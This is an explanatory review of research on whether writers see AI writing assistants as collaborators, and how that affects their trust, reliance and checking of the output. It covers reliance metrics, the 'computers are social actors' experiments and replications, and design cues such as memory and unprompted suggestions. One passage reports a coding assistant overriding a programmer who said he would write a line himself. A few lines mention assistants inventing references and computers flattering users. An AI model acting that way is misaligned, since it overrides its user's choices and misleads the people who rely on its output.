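# Seeing an AI writing assistant as a collaborator: how the perception forms and what it does to trust and reliance

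## What trust and reliance mean for a writing assistant, and how they are measured

An AI writing assistant is a system that drafts, continues, edits or comments on a person's text. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text. ChatGPT is the best-known product people use this way. Researchers study the texts these assistants help produce. They also study what writers think the assistant is, how much they believe it, and how closely they read its output before using it under their own name.

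Among UK undergraduates, 94% use generative AI to support assessed work, according to the Higher Education Policy Institute's 2026 survey, cited in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026). In 2024, 66% used AI in any way at all. However, "support" is broad enough to include both students who weigh every suggestion and students who hand in the output unread.

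Writing assistants come in four main forms. Inline completion suggests the next few words or sentences at the cursor, and the writer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Research editors such as CoAuthor, which was used to collect writing sessions with the early model GPT-3, roughly fit this form. In the chat form, the writer types requests in one panel, composes in another, and copies text across by hand. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) used this layout with GPT-4.1. A commenting assistant writes comments in the margin, as a reviewer would, without changing the draft. An agent edits the document directly in response to an instruction such as "cut this by a third". Research on agents is thin because they are recent, but *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) cites a February 2026 paper by Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek on documents that several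 people and several AI agents edit together.

The steps a writer must take to add machine text to a document depend on the assistant's form. With inline completion the writer presses a key, and with chat the writer copies and pastes. When an agent edits the document directly, the text is already there and the writer must act to remove it. This difference affects every measure of reliance below.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

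The *perceived role* of an assistant is what the user takes it to be, such as a tool, an adviser, a collaborator or a rival. Hossain and Nawmi's interviewers told students that some people call these systems "thinking partners", others "productivity tools" and others "crutches", and asked which description fit them. The answer describes how a student sees the assistant, but it doesn't show whether the student believes or uses what the assistant produces.

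Researchers borrow their vocabulary for trust and reliance from older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. The standard reference is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or letting it decide. In their account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

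Circumstances often prevent people from relying on something they trust, or lead them to rely on something they don't. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the reverse case, in which a customer distrusts the bank's adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. Similarly, a student with forty minutes to a deadline may paste in a paragraph she doubts, relying on the assistant without trusting it much.

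A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was .425, so the ratings explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

*Overreliance* also has a history in research on automation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the ordinary use of automation from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, in which people rely on a system when they should be monitoring it. Disuse is neglect of a system that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for what happens to the person left doing the rest of it. For a writer, misuse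 would be keeping a reference that the assistant made up, and disuse would be dismissing a correct warning that two paragraphs contradict each other.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's ability, and distrust when it falls short. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a failed navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how strongly trust responds when ability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole machine. Specificity is probably the harder of the two to achieve with a writing assistant. A sensible writer would trust it to different degrees when it fixes commas, summarises a source or supplies a date, but it does all three in the same window and the same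 fluent prose.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence on resolution with a generative tool. The researchers showed 577 US adults a system that draws diagrams from written prompts, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the demonstrations. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if the diagram came out right. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the demonstrated error rates had carried over to participants' own attempts, a risk-neutral bidder should have offered about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between the lowest and highest error rates, the average bid therefore fell by 6 cents, while the tool's expected value fell by about 20. Some of the participants' caution may have been about the prompts they had to write, but the small drop in bids still looks a lot like low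 resolution.

### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

An overall rate of following advice cannot show overreliance, because following good advice is sensible. Many experiments therefore split the rate by whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues argue that even this is too coarse. Somebody who ends up agreeing with correct advice may have been going to say the same thing anyway. Their remedy is to ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then ask again. They throw out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, and compute two ratios from what remains:

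*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right.

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases where the person kept their own answer, out of all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

In an invented example, a copy editor marks each of 100 factual claims in a manuscript as true or false. An assistant then gives its own verdict on each claim, and the editor makes the final decision.

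| Editor's first verdict | Assistant's verdict | Claims | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her verdict |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her verdict |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Holds firm in 9 |

She accepted the assistant's good advice on 15 of 25 claims, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. The 10 claims where she refused it are under-reliance. She kept her correct verdict against the assistant's bad advice on 9 of 15 claims, so her relative self-reliance is also 60%. The 6 claims where she gave up a correct verdict are overreliance. Alone she would have got 65 claims right, and the assistant alone would have got 75. Together they get 50 + 15 + 9 = 74. Her reliance is not appropriate by Schemmer and colleagues' strict definition, which requires the pair to do better than either member alone. An editor who simply copied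 the assistant would get 75 claims right, one more than the pair, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier that long predates chatbots. They picked the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in only 29.59% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 71.87%, so their main error was rejecting correct advice. Highlighting the words behind the classifier's prediction raised the switching rate to 38.87% but did not significantly change how often they resisted wrong advice.

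In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The interval is wide, but the direction shows why researchers want both ratios, because a single score could have stayed the same while people got better at taking good advice and worse at refusing bad advice. Resistance to bad advice also varies a great deal between tasks. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode incorrect advice about 40% of the time, and explanations made no measurable difference to that rate.

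Researchers have not agreed on names for the different patterns of reliance. A review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), tabulates the terms they use for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Switching from a wrong first answer to correct advice is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another, and "beneficial over-reliance" in a third. Readers who see "overreliance" in an abstract should therefore check what the experimenters counted.

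### Why the ratios fit prose badly

Both ratios require an answer that the person gave beforehand and a correct answer to show who was right. A writer who asks for an opening paragraph usually has neither, because she hasn't written her own version and many different openings would work. Hossain and Nawmi's main criticism of the older measures is that writing is extended and open-ended, with no single recommendation to accept or reject. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same problem for personal and moral advice, where there may be no objectively correct answer.

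An experimenter could ask the writer to draft a paragraph before seeing the assistant's version. This restores the prior answer, but the writer has to start without help, and getting help with starting is a large part of why people turn to an assistant. The ratios still work for the parts of a text that can be checked, such as dates, quotations and references, but not for tone, emphasis or the order of an argument. A study could plant errors in the checkable parts and count how many survive into the final draft.

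Overreliance needs a broader definition for writing than for a quiz, where it means accepting a wrong answer. In writing, it should include accepting output that the user should have rejected, corrected or checked. A lawyer who files a generated brief without reading it has over-relied on the assistant even if every citation is real, and measuring outcomes alone would not detect this.

The simplest substitute researchers use is the **acceptance rate**, the share of the assistant's suggestions that the writer accepts. A writer who accepts 12 of 40 suggestions has an acceptance rate of 30%. The rate is easy to log with inline completion, but it counts a two-word suggestion the same as a full paragraph and includes suggestions that the writer accepts and then deletes a minute later. It also misses rejected suggestions whose ideas the writer then puts in her own words. The rate is hard to interpret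 when an agent edits the text directly, because a writer who leaves a change in place may approve of it or may not have looked at it.

The **AI-written share of the final text** comes from a log of where each character originated. If 300 words of a 400-word essay were pasted from the assistant and kept, the share is 75%. This measures volume better, but it counts everything the writer retyped as her own, including close paraphrase. It also doesn't distinguish a thesis from filler, so two essays can have the same share when the person supplied the argument in one and the linking sentences in the other.

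Where no such log exists, researchers compare the texts. **ROUGE-3** counts three-word sequences. Suppose the assistant writes:

*The city should plant more trees along busy roads.*

Nine words contain seven overlapping sequences of three: "the city should", "city should plant", "should plant more", "plant more trees", "more trees along", "trees along busy" and "along busy roads". The writer's essay says:

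*The city should plant more trees near schools.*

Four of the assistant's seven sequences appear in it, so the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57. If the writer had instead written "Busy roads need extra trees, and the council ought to provide them", the score would be zero, even though the proposal is the assistant's. The score would rise to 0.71 for "The city should not plant more trees along busy roads", which contradicts the proposal but contains five of the seven sequences.

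ROUGE-3, as Park and colleagues use it, is the fraction of the *assistant's* text that appears in the essay, so it can understate reliance. A writer who receives 1,000 words over a long chat and submits one 100-word passage unchanged scores around 0.1, although the assistant wrote everything she submitted. The measure can also overstate reliance, because chat models tend to restate what the user has just told them. Park and colleagues remove those restatements before counting so that the writer's own ideas aren't attributed to the model.

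**Similarity of meaning** is meant to catch the paraphrase that ROUGE-3 misses. A second model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where 1 means they point the same way. Texts on the same subject can score high even if neither writer saw the other's work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) compared people's short responses to a story with an AI suggestion. The similarity score was 0.676 for people who had seen the suggestion and 0.642 for those who had not, a gap too small to rule out chance. The measure is therefore of little use without a comparison group that wrote unaided, since a score of 0.68 could otherwise be mistaken for heavy borrowing.

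All four measures record how much of the machine's text or meaning ended up in the writer's text, but not whether the writer examined it. Welzel and Vincent therefore call what they measure "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where someone has shown harm.

### Kinds of reliance as well as amounts

Hossain and Nawmi go further. They suggest that if no correctness score is available, and the amount of machine text is a poor guide to what the writer was doing, reliance in writing may be several different behaviours that a single scale combines. Their GenAI Reliance Types Scale tries to measure those behaviours separately.

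They began from theory, asking how much of the planning, monitoring and judging the writer keeps in any episode of use, and how much of the writing she hands over. From these questions they derived four types of reliance. *Strategic* reliance is planned and critical. In *instrumental* reliance, the writer hands over bounded chores such as rephrasing or condensing. In *dependent* reliance, she hands over nearly everything, with little scrutiny. In *dialogic* reliance, she treats the assistant as someone to talk the text through with, over many rounds. They wrote 25 statements, three faculty reviewers cut these to 20, and respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "I rarely question the accuracy or reliability of suggestions provided by generative AI tools" is a Dependent item. One Dialogic item is about using the tools "as brainstorming partners".

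The validation sample was 382 undergraduates at one US university, with no racial majority, and 14 of them also gave interviews. Hossain and Nawmi tested six models of how the answers should cluster. Their own four-type model failed, reaching .795 on a standard index of fit where 1 is perfect and .90 is the usual minimum. A five-part model, also specified in advance, reached .916. It splits Strategic reliance into planning how to use the tool and evaluating its output, and students reported far more evaluating (an average of 5.11) than planning (3.54). The five-part model fit equally well for men and women, for students who were and weren't the first in their family at college, and for science and non-science majors.

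The best evidence that reliance comes in different kinds is the near-zero correlation (−.09) between Critical evaluation and Dependent reliance. If reliance were one quantity, students who check a lot should depend much less on the tools, but they hardly do. The amount of reliance also seems to matter, since Instrumental and Dialogic reliance correlate at .77 with each other, and at .53 and .55 with Dependent reliance. Hossain and Nawmi reasonably attribute the .77 to volume of use, because students who use the tools often will agree with many statements about using them.

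The scale's results call for some caution because they rely entirely on self-report, with no chat logs to compare against. The outcomes used to validate the scale came from the same survey and were also statements about using AI. Students may well overstate how much they check AI output. Seven of the 14 students interviewed described handing their work over to AI wholesale, but all seven said this was something they used to do. One said, "I used to use AI to do almost all of my assignments." Only 17 of the 382 survey respondents had Dependent reliance as their highest score. All 14 interviewees also moved between types of reliance depending on the task, so the scores describe mixtures of habits and do not sort students into groups.

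The Dialogic results are the most relevant to what happens when a writer sees the assistant as a partner. Students who reported more back-and-forth with it also reported more dependence (.55) and more critical evaluation (.37). But conversing with an assistant is not the same as believing it is a collaborator, and a one-time survey can't show which habit came first. If the perception does cause overreliance, it has to do so through several steps. Social cues, which are features people associate with other people, such as conversation or a name, would have to shape the role the writer thinks the assistant has. That role, together with the convenience of having a draft to react to, would make starting easier. Repeated easy starts would build trust, trust would reduce checking, and the unchecked text would then affect the writer's sense of authorship, memory, opinions and skill. Any of these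 steps could fail to happen. An easy start may also be enough to reduce checking on its own, even in a writer who has only ever thought of the assistant as software.

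## Why people treat a computer as a teammate

A person can know that a machine is software and still be polite to it. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began collecting examples of this. Their general claim, which they named "computers are social actors", is that people apply social rules to machines they know are not people. Their standard test was to take a known finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again.

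Their best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually judge someone more kindly when that person asks for feedback than when a third party does. In 1994 Nass's team had a computer present students with facts about American culture, test them, and then praise its own teaching. It had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". Ten students then rated the session on the same machine, and ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one, as if the first group were being polite to the computer.

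In other experiments, people rated a computer's performance more highly after it flattered them. They also thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships than one with a male voice. Yet participants denied that computers should be treated as social beings.

### Habit or belief

Researchers have two main explanations for why people treat a computer as a teammate. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) attributed it to unthinking habit. Because only other people have talked back for most of a person's life, words and turn-taking trigger a learned routine before the person considers whether it fits. Reeves and Nass also proposed an evolutionary explanation, that human brains developed when only living creatures behaved socially.

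The rival explanation is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. Nass and Moon defined it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics" and argued that it could not account for their results. People might also be responding to the programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested this in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* by giving everyone the same session and telling only some of them that they were dealing with the programmers. If people already have the programmer in mind, being told this should not change how they respond. Research of this kind suggests that people can respond to the computer itself.

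If people treat a computer as a teammate because they believe it is humanlike, rather than out of habit, they should say so when asked. A denial therefore counts against belief, but it rules out only deliberate anthropomorphism. In an experiment by Kim and Sundar, described in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022), participants denied treating a website as humanlike but still attributed personal features to it, so anthropomorphism can evidently be unthinking too.

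Belief should also grow stronger as the machine looks more human, but in a 2010 experiment by Lee, which Xu and colleagues also review, humanlike characters on the screen did not make a computer's flattery work any better. Habit should be strongest when people think least. Lee's less analytical participants did respond more to flattery, but participants under heavy mental load became more suspicious of the computer's feedback, which is the opposite of what we would expect from habit. To avoid direct questions, Xu and colleagues used a statistical method that maps how differently people respond to various technologies. Their 834 participants' maps fitted unthinking habit better than deliberate belief.

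Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that both explanations are right in different cases. A machine with a face, a gaze and a human-sounding voice triggers the automatic response. With fewer cues, people have to attribute human qualities to the machine deliberately, as when a driver names a car. A writing assistant is hard to place in this scheme because Lombard and Xu class language as a weak cue but think responsiveness is enough by itself, and a text-only assistant has little except these two cues.

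Reminding people that the assistant is only software might correct a mistaken belief about what it is, but it would probably do little to change a habit they follow even though they already know this.

### The 1996 teammate experiment

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested whether what makes people feel like a team also works when the teammate is a computer. Research on human groups suggested that strangers feel like a team when they share a label, such as a badge with a team name, or when they are interdependent, meaning each member's result depends on how the whole team does. The experiment tested both on 56 undergraduates, in sessions of about 50 minutes.

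Each student read a story about being stranded in the desert and ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a pistol, by their importance for survival. The student then went to another room and discussed the items with a computer.

The experimenters then told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and the other half that they were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. This produced four groups: team label and shared evaluation, team label only, shared evaluation only, and neither.

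The student then saw the computer's ranking. The program produced it by rearranging the student's own list according to a fixed rule, so that an item the student ranked second always came fifth on the computer's list. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement. The student and the computer next exchanged comments on each item, and the computer's comments were identical in all four groups. Finally, the student ranked the items again and filled in questionnaires. The experimenters measured conformity by how close the final ranking came to the computer's.

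The paper reports its results as F values, which compare the differences between group averages with the differences among people in the same group. If a treatment does nothing, F should be around 1. Suppose two groups of 28 people differ by one point on a ten-point scale, and the standard deviation within each group (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 1.5 points. F is then 6.2. With a difference of half a point, it would be 1.6. In an experiment of this size, chance alone produces an F above about 4 once in 20 experiments, and above about 12 once in 1,000.

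| Measure | Team label | Shared evaluation | Label and evaluation combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being a team | 0.88 | 12.46 | 0.37 |
| Similarity to the computer | 0.02 | 10.64 | 2.73 |
| Own cooperativeness | 0.02 | 27.90 | 1.22 |
| Openness to influence | 0.02 | 14.34 | 0.00 |
| Quality of the computer's information | 0.96 | 8.62 | 1.74 |
| Friendliness of the information | 0.62 | 4.92 | 0.09 |
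| Conformity of the final ranking | 0.23 | 10.80 | 0.01 |

Shared evaluation raised all seven measures, and the label raised none. If the groups were the same size, the F values convert to increases of about 0.9 standard deviations in both team feeling and conformity, which is a large effect in psychology.

With 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation. Nass and colleagues are therefore too confident when they argue that the label's failure was not due to a small sample because the label's F values are all below 1. They also suggest that a label works only when it can make people feel interdependent. If so, the label should have helped the students who shared an evaluation, but the last column of the table shows no sign that it did. The label "blue" may simply mean very little. A label that carries expectations, such as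 "AI employee" in a 2026 experiment, could have more effect.

The experiment also does not establish whether feeling like a team caused the students to conform. The researchers assigned shared evaluation at random, but they could not assign the feeling. Shared evaluation may have made students feel like a team, which led them to follow the computer. Or students may have paid more attention to the computer's advice just because they expected to share its evaluation, and the team feeling may have arisen too without adding to the conformity.

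Conformity here measures how much students relied on the computer, but not whether they relied on it too much, because the experimenters did not score the final rankings against an expert's. Still, the computer's list was only a reshuffled version of the student's own, so there was no particular reason to expect that moving towards it would improve the answer.

### What shared evaluation means for a writer

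A writing assistant's output becomes part of the user's work, so a student loses marks if the assistant's paragraph contains a false date. Nass and colleagues point out that people depend on the computer's performance in almost any task they use it for, and that a designer may only need to draw attention to this dependence to make them feel part of a team. If their result carries over to AI writing assistants, users could feel that they are on a team with one that has no name or personality, just because its sentences are in their essay.

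The comparison has a weakness, though, because an essay writer's situation is also fairly similar to that of the students without a shared evaluation. Those students, too, could put the computer's suggestions into a ranking that counted as their own work, and nobody grades a writer's assistant. The two conditions differed in whether the student had reason to think the computer's performance would decide their own result. A writer is more likely to think so when the assistant has drafted whole paragraphs than when it has corrected some commas. Being solely responsible could also make the writer check *more* carefully, because nobody else will take the blame.

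### People respond more strongly to a human partner

Nass and colleagues also concluded that being on a team with a computer has the same effects as being on a team with a person. But none of their participants had a human partner, and they relied on earlier research for the comparison. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, made the comparison within one experiment, using the same desert task. They told some of their 130 students that they were typing to a computer program and others that they were typing to a student next door. Both groups actually received scripted replies from the same program.

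Students who thought their partner was human wrote 34.9 words per comment and spent longer on each one than students who thought it was a computer, who wrote 27.9. The groups differed more in how often they made remarks that build or contest a relationship, such as compliments, advice, personal disclosures and sarcasm. Students made an average of 11.9 of these to a partner they thought was human and 2.8 to one they thought was a computer. Assertive students became hostile towards a bossy partner they thought was human, but stayed calm when they thought the same replies came from a computer. The two groups still rated their partner as equally expert.

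Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, found a similar split in mock job interviews with 40 students. All heard the same recorded voice, but they smiled more and filled more silences when they believed the interviewer was human. Their ratings of the interviewer did not clearly differ, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

These experiments refute the claim that people treat computers and people alike, but not the weaker claim that people respond to computers socially. Participants made an average of 2.8 relationship remarks to a computer program, which is still more than people would normally make to a tool. Given the equal ratings of expertise, people may take a machine's writing advice just as seriously as a person's while putting much less effort into the relationship.

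### Failed replications and familiar machines

Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, came closest to repeating the half of the 1996 experiment that dealt with labels. Their 60 students worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included the computers. Overall, the groups did not differ. Among the 28 students with more computer experience, those with a computer on their team rated its information as worse. Their final desert rankings were also further from its suggestions than those of students who worked alone (32.7 against 20.8).

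Johnson and Gardner explain this as a "black sheep" effect, in which a group turns on a member who lets it down. They take the rejection as evidence that people had accepted the computer as a teammate. But if following the computer's advice and rejecting it both show that people see it as a teammate, no result could count against the thesis. The subgroup was also small, with about nine students per condition. The safer reading is that calling a computer a team member does not reliably make people follow its advice, which agrees with the 1996 result for the label.

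Other findings have failed to replicate. In a 1997 experiment by Fogg, people did more favours for a computer that had helped them. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, found no such effect among 54 participants, though they had excluded seven people who did an unusually large number of favours. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2020 study that looked for the politeness effect with robots and did not find it.

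The most direct challenge comes from *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), which repeated the 1994 politeness experiment with the original scripts and 132 participants, more than six times as many as in the two original groups. Participants gave the computer an average rating of 5.7 whether they answered on that computer or on another one. Heyselaar argues that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and e-mail, so a computer that praised itself was a novelty. Heyselaar also cites a study in which people found a chatbot less likeable and less believable each time they talked to it over three weeks.

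Heyselaar's result doesn't show that the original effect faded. That effect was very large and came from ten people per group, and small experiments that find large effects often exaggerate them, so it may never have been that big. Heyselaar also mentions that modern participants may assume all computers share data through the cloud, in which case they could have been polite on both machines. If habituation did weaken the effect, that would be a serious problem for the evolutionary version of the thesis, because an inherited reflex should not disappear in 30 years, though a learned habit could.

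Johnson and Gardner report that in their earlier work with Wiles, flattery from a computer worked on experienced users but not on inexperienced ones. Experience may also change social behaviour without removing it. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a proposal that people gradually build "human-media" routines to use in place of the ones they use with each other. A writer who types "shorter" without a greeting or a thank-you may be following such a routine.

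### Whether the thesis holds for chatbots

The Stanford experiments mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out. A current chatbot responds to what the user wrote and may adapt to that user over many sessions. Researchers disagree about whether the thesis holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects that it does, because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that users have become harder to impress, so a generic text box no longer triggers a social response. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) takes the thesis as a starting point for studying collaborative writing with an AI agent.

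Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, ran three experiments with 100 people each. They prompted language models to write like an anxious or a calm person, like an extrovert or an introvert, or to match or oppose the participant's own personality. Participants felt closer to an AI system that shared their traits, as people do with each other, even though they knew it was an AI. Since the experimenters created these personalities through language, text alone seems to be enough to produce this closeness.

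Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that replies from a language model created more closeness than replies from real people, but only when participants believed that a human had written them. This repeats Shechtman and Horowitz's result with far better replies than a 2003 script could offer. People respond socially to a chatbot they know is a machine, but less fully than when they believe they are talking to a person.

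Neither experiment made participants' results depend on the AI system's performance, the treatment that worked in 1996. They therefore support the general thesis for language models more than they support the finding about teams. Very capable models may also change what users want from a partner. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) describes early observations that some users of the strongest models want speed and precision, and regard tact and humility as wasted words. Such a user could rely on the assistant for every paragraph and still see it only as a powerful tool.

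## Features that make a writing assistant seem like a co-writer

Two writing assistants can run on the same language model but seem very different to a writer if one answers requests in a plain box and the other has a name, remembers last week's draft, and types its suggestions into the document letter by letter. Designers can add or remove most of these social cues without changing what the model writes, so the cues should be easy to test one at a time. In practice, researchers often change several together, and much of the evidence comes from studies of chatting, programming or imagined writing.

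### Conversation and first-person language

In a chat window, a writer makes a request, gets a reply that fits it, and can object or ask for more, so she may well infer that the assistant understood what she meant. To find the sources of this impression, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own languages, on everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% then rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32.1% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24.4% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5% its response speed.

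Fewer than 0.5% of participants brought up consciousness, but 75% rated the chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious when the researchers asked. Many of those ratings may reflect the question more than what people thought during the chat, which is a reason to be wary of anthropomorphism questionnaires in general.

The percentages are rough. They include complaints, so someone who found the replies unnaturally fast counts as mentioning speed. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the answers into categories and agreed only moderately well with human coders. But the errors would have to be very large to close the gap between 32.1% and 0.5%.

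A writer who uses chat also has to leave her draft to have the conversation. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, one participant described working with Gemini as "here's a spot, there's a spot", and another said she sometimes didn't know what to ask. So a suggestion beside the sentence a writer has just typed can feel more like working on the same text than chat does, even though chat lets her converse with the assistant.

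First-person language is a smaller cue inside the conversation. "I'd cut your second paragraph" sounds like the opinion of someone who has read the draft, whereas "Suggested deletion: paragraph 2" sounds like the output of a program. The evidence on this cue is thin. People in the 1994 politeness experiment were polite to the computer even though it didn't use "I". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to claim a body, emotions or humanity, and most people still found it humanlike. But neither experiment compared versions with and without "I", so how much the pronoun adds is unknown.

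Writers have also described how an assistant's wording affects them. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, each suggestion first described what the writer seemed to be doing and then asked a question. For an essay about tennis, a suggestion began "It looks like you are moving from general principles to concrete examples" and then asked which player's training routine might serve as an example. One participant said that openings like this put him and the assistant on the "same wavelength" and gave him confidence in whatever came next. That confidence is risky because a model can describe a draft accurately and then give bad advice about it. Another participant used the opening to check whether the assistant had understood her, which is closer to calibrated trust. A third found it a waste of time. Participants generally preferred questions to instructions because questions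 left the decision to them.

Warmth also affects the impression. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the warmth and competence of chatbots used by 115 people. Both traits predicted trust, but only warmth predicted how humanlike the chatbots seemed.

### Memory of earlier sessions

An assistant with memory can mention the chapter a writer was stuck on last Tuesday because the software keeps summaries of past conversations and adds them to the text the model receives at the start of the next one. The writer may instead infer that the assistant knows her and that they have a history.

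*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory makes people feel closer to a chatbot. The 992 participants discussed personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions. Another group's received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from the participant's answers to a long questionnaire. The third group's chatbot started afresh every day.

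Participants noticed the difference and rated both personalised chatbots as knowing them better, but they didn't feel closer to those chatbots. Average closeness was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without, and it rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose at similar rates in all groups. These increases seem to have come from growing familiarity with the chatbot rather than from its memory.

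The experiment also included a small test of reliance. After the last session, participants accepted or rejected the AI's ideas for unusual uses of a household item, believing that their bonus depended partly on choosing plausible ones. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted no more of the impossible ideas than those whose chatbot had no memory. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

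An AI system's memory of past chats may change how people see its role even when it doesn't make them feel closer to it. Akbulut and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, access to previous chats made an AI system seem more like a friend and less like a tool, but not more likeable. Both teams studied personal or political conversations, where remembering what somebody said can feel intimate. A writing assistant that remembers a preference for British spelling may seem more like software with saved settings.

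### Unprompted suggestions

If an assistant responds only when asked, the writer decides when they interact. If it comments without being asked, she may infer that it has been reading along and has noticed something.

The clearest numbers on the effect of an assistant's initiative come from programming. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), participants rated how much an AI assistant felt like a tool. The average was 5.67 for a version that waited for prompts and 3.61 for one that also acted unprompted. Mistakes could seem human too, as when one programmer told the assistant that he would write a line himself, and it answered "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line. He called this "true to the human experience".

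Writers may be more protective of their work. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), one participant liked unprompted help with phrasing, but said that merely seeing unrequested ideas for themes felt as if "my territory was invaded". The researchers expected unprompted suggestions to weaken people's sense of ownership, but found no decline. One reason may be that participants often couldn't tell which suggestions they had asked for. The researchers also suggest that people discard a suggestion more easily when they haven't put effort into a prompt. If they are right, an assistant that volunteers ideas could lead to less overreliance in this respect than one that waits to be asked, even though it seems more like a partner.

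*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* has the best record of what writers do with such suggestions. Sixteen employees of a large software company spent a week using an editor in which Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the suggestions. Each participant set up "partners" by choosing a name, an emoji, a role, and the situations in which the partner should step in. The "India Partner", for example, was meant to suggest examples from the Indian market. When a participant paused, finished a sentence or selected some text, a second model checked whether any partner was relevant. If one was, a small tag with its name appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

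Participants ignored 641 of the 1,100 tags (58%). They only read the suggestion in 20% of cases, and in the other 22% they asked the partner to write or revise text, most of which they kept. They ignored 64% of the tags that appeared after a pause, but only 35% of those that appeared after they selected text. A writer who highlights a sentence has more or less shown where the problem is, whereas one who stops typing for five seconds may just be thinking.

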